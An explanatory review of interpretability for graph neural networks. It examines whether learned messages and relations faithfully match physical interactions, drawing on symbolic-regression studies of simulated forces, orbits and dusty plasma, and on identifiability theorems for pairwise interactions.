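# Auditing graph and relational neural networks: are their learned relations faithful?

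## What is an explicit relation in a neural network, and when is it faithful?

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a solar system, the nodes are planets and an edge joins any two that pull on each other. A neural network is a function with many weights, which training adjusts so that the outputs fit a set of examples. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that updates each node of a graph using what it receives from its neighbours, the nodes it shares an edge with. Gori, Scarselli and colleagues proposed the first networks under that name in 2005. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), GNNs are now the default wherever data have relational structure. The same procedure can classify a scientific article from its citations or forecast global weather.

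An explicit relation is a quantity that a neural network computes for a particular pair of entities. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a separate quantity for each pair of nodes that share an edge, and anyone with access to the model can inspect it. In an ordinary network, every input can mix with every other from the first layer on, and no intermediate number belongs to a particular pair of inputs. Explicit relations are easy to find, but it is harder to establish whether they describe what the model has learned, and harder still to establish whether they match the system that produced the data.

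### One step of message passing

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, write the state of node i as v_i, a list of numbers such as a position and a velocity. The network first computes a vector, the message, for each edge:

e_ij = φ_e(v_i, v_j)

Here i is the node that receives the message and j the node that sends it. The function φ_e is a small neural network, the same one for every edge. The GNN then adds up all the messages that arrive at node i and passes the sum to a second small network, the node update φ_v, along with the node's own state:

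v_i′ = φ_v(v_i, Σ_j e_ij)

The result is the node's new state, or a prediction about it. The order of the neighbours doesn't affect the sum, and a node can have any number of them. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) gives a general version in which φ_e can also take attributes of the edge, such as the stiffness of a spring, and of the whole system, such as a gravitational field.

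Three balls sit on a line at positions 1, 2 and 4, with one spring between balls 1 and 2 and another between balls 2 and 3. Each ball's state is its position. The message is the difference in position, φ_e(v_i, v_j) = v_j − v_i, which acts as a pull towards the neighbour and grows with distance. The update moves each ball by half of the total pull on it.

| Ball | State | Messages received | Sum | New state |
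|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | e_12 = 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | e_21 = −1, e_23 = 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | e_32 = −2 | −2 | 3 |

Most GNNs repeat the step several times, and with each round a node is influenced by nodes one edge further away. In the second round, the message from ball 2 to ball 1 is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. If ball 3 starts at position 6 instead of 4 and nothing else changes, that message becomes 2, even though ball 3 has no edge to ball 1. Although the message is indexed by one pair, its value depends on all three balls, so it cannot be read as a fact about that pair alone.

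The other basic form has no node update. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, described the Relation Network, which computes a single answer for a whole set of objects o_1, …, o_n:

RN(O) = f( Σ_i,j g(o_i, o_j) )

The model applies g to every pair of objects, sums the outputs, and applies f to the sum to get the answer. To compute the total distance between the three balls, g could return the distance between two balls and f could halve the sum, since each pair is counted twice. The answer would be 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. In practice both functions are neural networks, and training determines what they compute. Santoro and colleagues call the output of g a "relation". The designer does not specify which pairs matter, so training has to make g distinguish pairs that bear on the answer from pairs that do not.

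### Where explicit relations sit

Messages and the outputs of g are the same kind of thing. Counting them together, an explicit relation can sit in five places:

- A message is the vector that a GNN computes for one edge from the two nodes it joins.
- An inferred edge is a model's own estimate of whether two entities interact, or in what way, for data that arrive without a graph.
- An attention weight is a single number for a pair, scaled against the receiver's other neighbours, that sets how much of the sender's vector enters the receiver's update.
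- An edge score rates how much an edge matters to a prediction. A separate method can compute it after training, or the network can compute it and then predict from the high-scoring part of the graph, in which case it is a self-explainable GNN.
- A pair representation is an array with one vector for every pair of entities, which the model revises layer by layer. Some models of protein structure keep one for every pair of amino acids.

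An edge score from a separate method can be wrong about the model because the model does not use it to make predictions. The model does use its messages, so the only possible error is in how a person interprets them. Suppose each message has two components and φ_v multiplies the second by zero. Even if the second component tracked the distance between two balls perfectly, it would explain nothing about the model's predictions.

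An edge in the input is assumed, not learned by the model. Battaglia and colleagues note that including an edge assumes a relation between two nodes, while omitting it assumes that they do not influence each other directly. Road maps and chemical formulas supply the edges. For visual scenes and groups of agents, which do not, the simplest remedy is to connect every entity to every other, which means 999,000 directed edges for 1,000 entities. Most of those pairs may have nothing to do with each other, but the network still computes a message for each one, so the presence of a message is not evidence of an interaction.

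### Why researchers expected to be able to read them

The expectation goes back to the papers that made these designs popular. *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) used separate functions for relations and objects. The relation function, f_R, takes two objects and the attributes of their relation and computes the effect of one on the other. The object function, f_O, takes an object and the sum of the effects on it and predicts its velocity at the next time step. The design resembles a physics simulator, which calculates the forces between pairs of objects before moving them.

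The interaction network was tested on simulated gravitating bodies, bouncing balls, and strings made of masses and springs. For six bodies under gravity, its mean squared error was 0.25, compared with 79 for an ordinary network that received the same information in one long list and 76 for a version of the interaction network without f_R. In the bouncing-ball simulations, every pair of objects had an edge throughout, but each ball collided on fewer than 1% of the time steps, so the network had to learn when a relation made a difference. Its error was 0.0020, compared with 0.074 without f_R.

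These figures are good evidence that the network's predictions depend on the relation function, but they don't show what the function's outputs contain. Each effect was a list of 50 numbers, whereas a force in these two-dimensional simulations has two components, and the authors evaluated the network only by its prediction error. When a variant of it predicted potential energy far better than the ordinary network did, they wrote that it "presumably learns the gravitational and spring potential energy functions". This was a reasonable guess, but they did not check it. Cranmer and colleagues compared messages with forces four years later.

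The Relation Network's entities pose a further difficulty. Santoro and colleagues used the network to reach 95.5% accuracy on questions about images of simple solid shapes, where people score 92.6% and the best earlier network working from the images alone scored 68.5%. The gain was large on the many questions that compare objects. But the "objects" that went into g were cells of a grid of image features, and a cell could hold a piece of background or a texture as easily as a sphere. They chose this deliberately because it left the network free to form its own objects. As a result, a relation between two cells need not be a relation between two things that a person would name.

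Near the end of their 2018 paper, Battaglia and colleagues argue that the behaviour of graph networks "tends to be more interpretable" because people think of the world as objects and relations, and graph networks make a similar assumption. They leave this idea for future work, and they warn that a fully connected graph over image or text features may not correspond to the true entities.

The argument works for the inputs, where a node stands for a ball because the designer put the ball there. It does not extend to φ_e and φ_v, which are learned in training. Training penalises errors in the predicted velocities, so a message can differ from the true force without penalty as long as the velocities are right. To explain Relation Networks, *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) introduces a separate tool instead of taking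 the outputs of g as the explanation. The tool uses second derivatives of the network's output to measure how much a change in one object alters the importance of another.

### Faithful, constrained by training, or true

The claim that a network has "learned the interaction" can mean three things. It can mean that the relation is faithful to the model, meaning it describes what the trained model computes. It can mean that training constrained the relation, meaning other values would have fitted the training examples less well. Or it can mean that the relation is true to the system, meaning it matches the real interactions behind the data. *Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) separates the same three claims for networks that predict gene silencing by modified RNA, though its third claim is about predictions, not relations inside the model.

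The example of the balls shows that a relation can be faithful to the model without being constrained by training or true of the world. Suppose the network handles two kinds of link, springs and rigid rods, each with its own strength. The message is w_spring × (v_j − v_i) along a spring and w_rod × (v_j − v_i) along a rod. All the training examples contain springs only. Training brings w_spring to 1, which happens to match the real springs. The examples don't affect w_rod, which ends up at 0.7, left over from its random starting value. If the trained network is then given two balls at positions 1 and 3 with a rod between them, the message to the first ball is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the network moves the ball by half of that, 0.7. An auditor who reports this message has described the model faithfully. But training did not constrain the message, because setting w_rod to −3 would leave every prediction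 on the training examples unchanged. The message is also false of the world, since a rigid rod does not pull its ends together.

If a hidden magnet pulls two unconnected balls towards the same spot, a network with no record of the magnet might learn a message between them. The model would use that message and the training data would support it, though neither ball acts on the other. Conversely, a textbook diagram of spring forces can be true to the system but unfaithful to a network that gets the right answers in another way. A network can predict accurately in all of these cases, so the error figures for interaction networks cannot establish what f_R computes.

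The textbook diagram would also look right to a physicist. An explanation is plausible when people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, gives the example of a component that learns to write explanations from examples written by people. Its explanations can be persuasive without any guarantee that they describe the model, which the paper suggests may be the worst case. Explicit relations can also be plausible without being faithful, because a picture of arrows between balls looks like physics regardless of what the network does with the numbers behind the arrows.

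Researchers test explanations by changing parts of the input and checking whether the prediction changes. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation itself changes. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) took these two ideas from logic and causal inference because most real datasets have no correct explanation to compare against. The fidelity scores common in work on GNNs measure the same two properties. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) treats each as a matter of degree and combines them in a harmonic mean, so that a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other.

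In the first example with the balls, the spring between balls 1 and 2 is both sufficient and necessary to explain where ball 1 ends up after one round. It is sufficient because moving ball 3 doesn't affect ball 1, and necessary because removing the spring leaves ball 1 at 1 instead of 1.5. After two rounds, the spring is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because starting ball 3 at 6 moves ball 1's final position from 2 to 2.5.

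A network's design can also guarantee sufficiency. *A Self-Explainable Heterogeneous GNN for Relational Deep Learning* (2024) presents a network that computes only on the part of the graph it offers as its explanation. Nothing outside that part can affect the output, so the informative test for such a network is necessity. Neither test shows whether a relation is true of the system. The message of 1.4 along the rod passes both, because it is sufficient and necessary for the movement that the network predicts. The tests are also indirect measures of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

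## Do the messages between nodes match the real interactions?

Researchers choose the forces in a particle simulation, so they can compare a trained network's messages directly with the real interactions. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for gravity-like forces and a hanging string in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*. They reported that each component of a message was a weighted sum of the components of the force. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues extended the comparison to more kinds of force and several ways of training. The claim that a GNN's messages can be read as forces comes from these two papers.

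### Why a message should be a transformed force

Both papers give the same argument, which the first calls "non-rigorous". Write f_ij for the force on particle i from particle j. Forces add up, and if every particle has a mass of 1, its acceleration equals the sum of the forces on it. A GNN that predicts accelerations perfectly therefore satisfies

φ_v(v_i, Σ_j e_ij) = Σ_j f_ij

Suppose the network is also right when particle i has only one neighbour. Then there is one message and one force:

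φ_v(v_i, e_ij) = f_ij

Putting the left side of this equation in place of each force in the first one gives

φ_v(v_i, Σ_j e_ij) = Σ_j φ_v(v_i, e_ij)

The node update gives the same result whether it acts on the sum of the messages or on each message separately. A continuous function with this property is linear, so the update multiplies the message by a matrix. Call the matrix A_i, since it may depend on the state of the receiving particle. Then A_i e_ij = f_ij, and if A_i has an inverse,

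e_ij = A_i⁻¹ f_ij

The message is a linear transformation of the force. For example, suppose two forces, (3, 1) and (−1, 2), act on a particle in a plane. The first component of each message is the sum of the force's two components, and the second is their difference. The messages are then (4, 2) and (1, −3), which add up to (5, −1). The node update can recover the net force, (2, 3), by taking half the sum and half the difference of these two numbers. Each message contains the same information as its force, even though the components differ.

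The argument depends on three assumptions, one of which is that messages and forces have the same number of components. If a message has 100 components and a force has two, A_i has no inverse. The force is still a weighted sum of the message's components, but many different messages produce the same force.

The argument also requires A_i to be invertible. This is easy to satisfy when the lengths match, because a two-by-two matrix that can produce forces in every direction always has an inverse.

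The assumption about a single neighbour is harder to justify. In the 2020 simulations, which contained four or eight particles, every particle received three or seven messages, so the network was never trained on a particle that received only one. In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues described how, with long messages, φ_e could copy each sender's properties into a separate part of the message and φ_v could then compute all the forces. The predictions would be right for the number of bodies in training but might fail when another body is added.

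They tested this by training networks on four or six bodies and then changing the number. As bodies were added, errors grew sharply for networks whose messages had more components than the force, and much less for those whose messages had two or three components. This fits the explanation that long messages let the network compute forces partly in φ_v, though a change in error can't show where the computation happens.

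### Four ways to train the same network

The 2020 experiment used six force laws: attraction falling as 1/r, attraction falling as 1/r², electric charges, springs, damped springs, and a force that switches off below a certain distance. For each law, Cranmer and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps, in both two and three dimensions. They then trained GNNs to predict every particle's acceleration at a given moment from the positions, velocities, masses and charges, without including the forces in the training data.

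They trained the network under four regimes:

- The standard network had messages of 100 components and no restriction on them.
- The bottleneck network had two message components in two dimensions and three in three, matching the force.
- The L1 network had 100 components, but training added a penalty proportional to their absolute values. A component that did little for accuracy was pushed towards zero.
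- The KL network produced a mean and a variance for each of 100 components and drew the message at random from the resulting distributions. Its penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each distribution is from a standard normal one. A component that stays at the standard normal costs nothing and carries only noise.

To compare messages with forces, they selected as many message components as the system had dimensions (two or three), choosing those that varied most across the data. For the KL network, they ranked components by divergence instead. They then fitted each component as a weighted sum of the true force components. The R² of the fit is the share of the component's variation that the forces account for, and an R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

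| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

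The bottleneck networks agree with the derivation in all eight systems. The L1 networks do nearly as well on six of them, even though they were not given the right number of components. They fail completely on charges, and the paper gives no reason.

Networks with nearly equal prediction error can have very different messages, so the error gives almost no indication of whether the messages match the real interactions. On springs in two dimensions, the standard network had a test error of 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the bottleneck and 0.045 for L1. On charges in two dimensions, the bottleneck's error was 50 and L1's was 52, even though their R² values were 0.947 and 0.004. Only the KL networks were clearly worse at prediction, with an error of 1.7 on the two-dimensional springs.

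### What the fit measures

A high score is strong evidence in the bottleneck networks because the receiver gets information about other particles only through the two or three message components, and the fit covers all of them. If these components match the force up to a linear transformation, the network uses the transformed force.

A low score for a standard network is much weaker evidence, because the fit covers at most three of the network's 100 message components. For example, a network could encode a force f along a line in a message with two components, f + 10z and z, where z is an unrelated property of the pair that varies as much as f does. The node update can recover f exactly by subtracting ten times the second component from the first, and this also works after the messages are summed. But the fit would use the first component, which varies most, and f accounts for only 1/101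 of that component's variance, so the network would score about 0.01 even though it uses the exact force.

The derivation suggests that something like this could happen, because the step that makes the node update linear doesn't require equal lengths. In a perfect network, the force would therefore be a weighted sum of all 100 components. The right test for that would fit the force to the whole message, which is the reverse of the fit in the table. The low scores show that a person who inspects the most active components of a standard network will not find forces there, but the forces could still be in the message as a whole.

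The fit also uses one set of weights for all particles, whereas A_i can differ between receivers. A network that rescaled its messages according to the receiver's mass would therefore score lower, even though it satisfied the derivation. The bottleneck networks scored close to 1, so this was not a serious problem for them.

### From messages to formulas

The fit requires knowing the true forces, which are unknown in most scientific problems. Cranmer and colleagues therefore also tried to recover the force laws using symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of inputs and outputs. They used the software eureqa, which starts from simple formulas, repeatedly alters and recombines them at random, and keeps those that are accurate and short.

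They recorded 5,000 examples of the most active message component, together with the masses, the charges, the distance r between the particles and its components Δx and Δy. The search returned the best formula at each level of complexity, which is a count of the symbols with extra weight for operations such as logarithms. They then chose the formula at which the error fell most steeply, on a logarithmic scale, for each added symbol. For the 1/r law in two dimensions, the best formula with complexity 14 had an error of 2.48. At complexity 16 the error was 0.47, and at 18 it was still 0.42. They therefore chose the one at 16:

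message component = (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r²

Here m₂ is the sender's mass. A 1/r force has components proportional to m₂Δx/r² and m₂Δy/r², so the formula is a weighted sum of these components, as the derivation predicts.

The GNN makes this search feasible by splitting the problem. If the message function and the node update each have a billion candidate formulas, a search for both together must consider a billion times a billion combinations. Once the network has learned the two functions separately, two searches of a billion formulas each are enough. Eureqa converged on a meaningless equation that fitted poorly when it was run directly on the raw data for six bodies.

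For a controlled comparison, they switched to PySR, an open-source program for the same task. It recovered the force law from the bottleneck network in all eight systems in the table, from L1 in all six without charges, from KL in four, and from the standard network in none. The KL results do not follow the R² scores. PySR recovered the spring law in three dimensions, where R² was 0.214, but missed the 1/r² law in two dimensions, where it was 0.770. The paper also lists that same KL spring network among its failures, because eureqa had returned 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which depends on the spring's length only through the displacement. For the partly successful networks, the outcome evidently depends on the search as well as the messages.

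Symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not the messages contain a law. For the standard network on the 1/r law in three dimensions, the chosen formula divided by r and included the sender's mass, but it switched between two constants depending on whether Δz was positive. A physicist would probably be suspicious of that switch. But the spring formula from the KL network looks reasonable, and only someone who already knew the law could tell that it was wrong.

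Learning energies can work where learning forces fails. Another network in the same study output a single number for each pair, an energy, and derived the motion from the total energy. On charges, where L1 had failed, symbolic regression recovered the correct energy, proportional to q₁q₂/r, plus a few extra terms that depended only on the charges. These terms don't affect the motion because they don't change with position.

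### A formula for dark matter

The same paper applied the method to a problem with no known answer. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and Cranmer and colleagues took 215,854 of them from a simulation of the universe. They trained an L1 network with 100 message components to predict how far the density of matter at each halo exceeds the average, from the properties of that halo and its neighbours. After training, only one component varied noticeably, so the network had reduced the influence of each neighbour to a single number.

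Symbolic regression expressed this number as a sum over neighbours in which heavier halos contribute more and distant ones less. With its constants refitted to the data, the formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

The authors then repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of halos and obtained a formula of the same form. They used the missing halos to test how well the network and the formula extrapolate:

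| | Error on training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula extrapolates much better than the network it came from. This is a good result for science, but it is evidence against the formula as a description of the network. The network is more accurate on the training halos, so it computes something the formula leaves out. On the densest halos, their errors are very different, so their predictions must be too. Refitting the formula's constants to the halo data moves it further from the network, which then determines only the formula's form. The formula may be closer to the truth than the network, but it would badly mislead an auditor who used it to predict the network's behavior on dense halos.

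### The 2026 rerun

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) released a software package that automates the procedure for any part of a network, and used it to repeat the force experiment. They used four of the force laws, with four particles in two dimensions, and searched for a formula for each of the two most important message components. Their abstract calls the data "empirical", but the training data came from the 2020 paper's simulation code.

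They added a fifth regime, pruning, which starts with a long message and switches off the components that vary least during training. They present it as a way to match the bottleneck without knowing the number of dimensions in advance. But by their description, pruning continues until the message has as many dimensions as the system, so someone or something still has to determine where it stops.

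The counts below are for the correct form of the law. The 2020 column covers eight systems with one message component each, and the 2026 column covers four systems with two components each.

| Regime | Recovered in 2020 | Recovered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| KL | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Pruning | not included | 8 of 8 |

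Some of the 2026 successes are partial. Several formulas contain only Δx or only Δy, and one of the pruned messages for charges has a small constant added to a distance. The bottleneck result is still solid, since it held up in a new implementation. The KL result is not solid, because in two dimensions the KL network found the 1/r law but missed 1/r² in 2020, then found 1/r² but missed 1/r in 2026.

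The standard network did better than before, and its spring result supports the suspicion that unrestricted messages spread the force over many components. Tan and colleagues examined two of the 100 message components. Both had the right form for a spring but contained only the vertical displacement. The network still predicted accelerations well in both directions, so the horizontal force presumably reached the node update through some of the other 98 components.

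They also point out that the recovered formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² laws do not contain the receiver's mass. The force between two bodies depends on both masses, but the acceleration it causes in the receiver depends only on the sender's mass. The messages may therefore be accelerations, which the node update sums and passes on. This gives the same predictions as sending forces and dividing their sum by the receiver's mass, so training does not favor either. It would be more accurate to say that the messages match the forces up to a rescaling that can differ for each receiver.

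All of this depends on the network's pairwise structure. Tan and colleagues contrast it with a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues on transformers, the type of network used in language models. The transformers predicted planetary motion accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law.

Other researchers have used the method on physical fields, where the nodes are cells of a mesh and the messages describe what flows between them. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trained a GNN on the heat equation and recovered exactly a standard numerical scheme that updates each cell from its neighbours. The GNN recovered the scheme both when its training targets were the scheme's outputs and when its training signal was based only on the heat equation. The second result is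 more informative because nothing in that training specified the scheme.

For fields, there is no force whose dimension determines how many components a message should have. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) limits messages to one or two components, assuming that physical influences between neighbouring points are simple. This limit makes the search for a formula much easier, but it is a guess about the system.

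### Planets and plasma

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues moved from simulated particles to the solar system. They trained a GNN on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data came from a NASA ephemeris, a table of computed positions, so it is cleaner than raw telescope readings. The network was not given the masses and had to learn one number for each body.

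PySR tested more than a hundred million formulas on the trained edge function, and Newton's law of gravitation scored best. The learned masses had an average error of 9.1%. Replacing the edge function with this formula and retraining the masses reduced the error to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect any others, such as small moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so the data contain almost no information about the mass of a body that doesn't noticeably pull on anything.

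This success does not test the derivation, because the network had no learned node update. It summed the edge outputs and divided by the body's learned mass, following Newton's second law. It also made the force of body i on body j exactly opposite to that of j on i, following the third law. The edge output was therefore a force by construction, and the network had to learn how that force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result was possible only with these assumptions. As with dark matter, the formula predicted later orbits more accurately than the network did.

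In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) studied a laboratory system whose forces were not fully known. They suspended 9 to 18 charged plastic particles in a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and tracked them in three dimensions. Their model has three small networks trained together: one for the force between each pair of particles, one for forces from the surroundings and one for drag. It adds their outputs to predict horizontal acceleration. On data held back from training, the R² between predicted and measured acceleration was above 0.99 in all five experiments.

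Unlike the R² in the 2020 table, which compared messages with known forces, this one checks only the sum of the three parts. Yu and colleagues warn that an error in the other two parts could therefore cancel an error in the pair force. They limited this risk by giving each network only the inputs it needed. For instance, the pair network received the horizontal distance between two particles but not their horizontal positions.

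Another check doesn't require the true forces. A particle's mass can be calculated from its drag and, separately, from the forces between it and its neighbours. The two estimates agreed across the experiments. They depend on different parts of the model, so they would be unlikely to agree if the model had divided the acceleration wrongly. Their agreement is better evidence than low prediction error alone, though it tests the overall strength of the pair forces more directly than their exact shape.

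For two nearly identical particles at different heights, the force on one was about twice the force on the other at the shortest distance. With a larger difference in height, one of the particles was attracted to its neighbour instead of repelled. Each particle leaves a wake of ions beneath it, which attracts nearby particles. If Yu and colleagues had imposed equal and opposite forces, as Lemos and colleagues did for the planets, their model could not have represented these unequal forces.

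## Can the data determine the pairwise interactions at all?

Yu and colleagues warned that an error in one part of their plasma model could cancel an error in another. Errors in a GNN's messages and node update can cancel in the same way, and the prediction error does not reveal it. A quantity inside a model is identifiable if the data and the form of the model determine it uniquely, up to stated transformations such as a change of scale. Messages can be unidentifiable even with unlimited, noise-free data.

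Suppose a node receives forces of +2 and −1, so the net force is 1. One network uses the forces themselves as messages, and its node update returns their sum. A second network adds 5 to each message, and its node update subtracts 10 from the sum. Its messages are 7 and 4, which add up to 11, so it also predicts 1. Each set of messages is faithful to its own network, but only the first matches the actual forces. The second makes the two neighbours seem to pull in the same direction when they actually pull in opposite directions.

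### Shifts that the node update can undo

The added amount can be any function c of the receiving node's state. If the node has n neighbours and S is the sum of the messages it receives, the second network is

e′_ij = e_ij + c(v_i)

φ_v′(v_i, S) = φ_v(v_i, S − n·c(v_i))

The node update has access to v_i, so it can compute c(v_i) and subtract it n times. This leaves every prediction unchanged, whatever c is.

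A constant shift does little harm to the linear fits that Cranmer and colleagues used to compare messages with forces. If every message is the force plus 5, a fit with a constant term absorbs the 5, and R² is still 1. A shift that varies between receivers does more harm, because equal forces on different receivers can then produce different messages. If the shift is unrelated to the force and has nine times its variance, the force explains only a tenth of the variance in the messages, so R² is 0.1.

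The differences between messages to the same node do not change, since 7 − 4 equals 2 − (−1). An auditor could therefore fit a separate constant for each receiver. This recovers how the pull varies between neighbours, but not whether a given neighbour pulls or pushes.

Training on nodes with different numbers of neighbours can remove the freedom. The table applies the second network, which always subtracts 10, to one, two and three neighbours:

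| Forces | Net force | Messages | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | −3 |
| 2, −1 | 1 | 7, 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 2, −1, 4 | 5 | 7, 4, 9 | 20 | 10 |

The shift works only for two neighbours, so training on all three cases would penalise it. In the 2020 force experiment, a particle always had three neighbours or always had seven, so a network trained on one of those sizes could add a shift. The data did not rule out a shift that varied between receivers, but the bottleneck networks evidently didn't add much of one, or their R² would have been lower.

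Varying the number of neighbours does not rule out a constant shift in the messages if the node update can infer that number. A message with several components can include one that always equals 1, and the sum of that component is the number of neighbours. If every message is shifted by 5, the update can then subtract 10 for two neighbours and 15 for three, and get the right answer in both cases. Averaging the messages instead of adding them also allows the shift, because the average changes by 5 however many neighbours there are.

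Penalizing the size of the messages only partly helps. An L1 penalty would rule out the shift of 5, because the absolute values of the shifted messages add up to 11, compared with 3 for the originals. But it would not rule out subtracting 1 from each original message, which gives 1 and −2, because their absolute values also add up to 3.

### What the identifiability theorems cover

Two papers from 2026 prove that certain models do have identifiable interactions. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, study a model that forecasts each variable in a set of time series from the recent values of the others:

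x̂_i = β_i + Σ_j f_ij(x_j) · Π_k g_ijk(x_k)

Here f_ij is the basic effect of source j on target i. Each gate g_ijk, a positive function of another variable k, strengthens or weakens that effect. For example, temperature might gate the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone. This model has a separate function for every edge, whereas a GNN applies one message function to all edges.

Some changes to the model are harmless because they leave its output the same, such as doubling f while halving a gate, reordering the gates, or adding a gate that always equals 1. Kuskova and colleagues rule out the first by requiring every gate to average 1, and the last by dropping gates that have no effect. They leave the order of the gates free because it has no meaning.

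Their theorem states that if two models normalised in this way make the same forecasts, then they have the same contribution from each edge, the same gates and the same functions. It requires three things:

- The contributions of different edges cannot cancel. This holds, for instance, if the sources are independent and no variable appears in more than one edge.
- The variables of an edge take every combination of values within their ranges, so no variable is a function of the others.
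- The functions are continuous, and no basic effect is zero over a whole region of its inputs.

It is also a theorem about the exact average behaviour of the system, which a finite sample only approximates.

The first requirement rules out most message passing, because the receiver's state enters every message it gets. Kuskova and colleagues show that when two edges share a variable, one edge can gain a function of that variable while the other loses the same function. In the example with two forces, adding 5 to one message and subtracting 5 from the other gives 7 and −6. The sum is still 1, so the node update doesn't have to change. This can happen even when the inputs are independent.

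A second result allows edges to share gates, as long as the source of one edge is never a gate on another. It requires a further condition on the data distribution and recovers only the part of each contribution that involves the source. The result does not cover GNNs, but there is a close parallel in how they pass messages. The data can determine how a message depends on its sender, but not any part that depends only on the receiver.

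The second requirement concerns the data, so it can be checked before training. If two candidate gates always have equal values x, then gates proportional to e^(2x) and 1 have the same product as two gates proportional to e^x. No amount of data from that system can separate them. To measure how close a dataset is to this situation, Kuskova and colleagues take the covariance matrix of the candidate variables' recent values and compute its effective rank from the eigenvalues λ, which are the variances along independent directions:

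r_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions the data occupy. Two uncorrelated variables with equal variance have eigenvalues 1 and 1, so their effective rank is 4/2 = 2. If the variables are identical, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the effective rank is 4/4 = 1. In simulations where the maximum was 4, the effective rank fell from 3.00 to 1.54 as two gate variables became more correlated. At correlations of 0.99 and 1, none of the ten runs found the right gates.

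The authors pair this measure with a check after training, in which they fit the model twice from different random starting points and see whether the same gate comes out on top. On real data, the two checks gave these results:

| Data | Effective rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing air, effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone | 4.035 to 4.119 | Temperature, the expected gate, ranked first at all four sites |
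| Beijing air, effect of fine on coarser particles | below 3.02 | Wind speed, the expected gate, never ranked first |
| Development indicators, effect of resource rents on growth | 4.47 | The two fits chose different gates |
| Stock-market volatility | 1.49 to 1.97 | The two fits agreed 44% of the time |

The volatility result is the most useful warning. Within a single fit, the top gate scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the runner-up, so a researcher who trained the model only once would have seen a clear winner. The case for the effective rank is weaker, because the measure has no cut-off between high and low and the contrast within the Beijing data rests on two hypotheses. The paper also gives 4 as the maximum for the development indicators, which must be a mistake because the value it reports is higher.

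A high effective rank does not rule out the shifts described above, which exist even when all the inputs are independent. Training a GNN twice and comparing its messages could expose them, but only if the two runs learn different shifts. Kuskova and colleagues similarly note that agreement in their own check supports a result without proving it correct. They consider disagreement strong evidence that the model cannot recover the interaction reliably, but not that no interaction exists.

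The other theorem gives effects that depend on the receiver alone a term of their own. Liu, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems*, model the motion of particle i as

dX_i = ( L(X_i) + Σ_j a_ij Φ(X_j − X_i) ) dt + σ dW_i

L is the particle's own drift, Φ is a single interaction function that all pairs share, and a_ij ≥ 0 is the strength of j's influence on i. The last term is random noise. Doubling Φ and halving every a_ij leaves the dynamics unchanged, so each particle's incoming strengths are scaled until their squares add up to 1. In the version the theorem covers, each particle also has its own multiplier on L, scaled in the same way.

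With these scales fixed, the theorem guarantees that only one combination of strengths, drift and interaction function reproduces the average motion exactly. Its main condition, joint coercivity, roughly requires the average squared size of the total to be at least a fixed fraction of the squared sizes of its parts, so large parts cannot cancel the way the added 10 and the subtracted 10 did in the first example. But this condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Liu and colleagues do not show that their data satisfy it.

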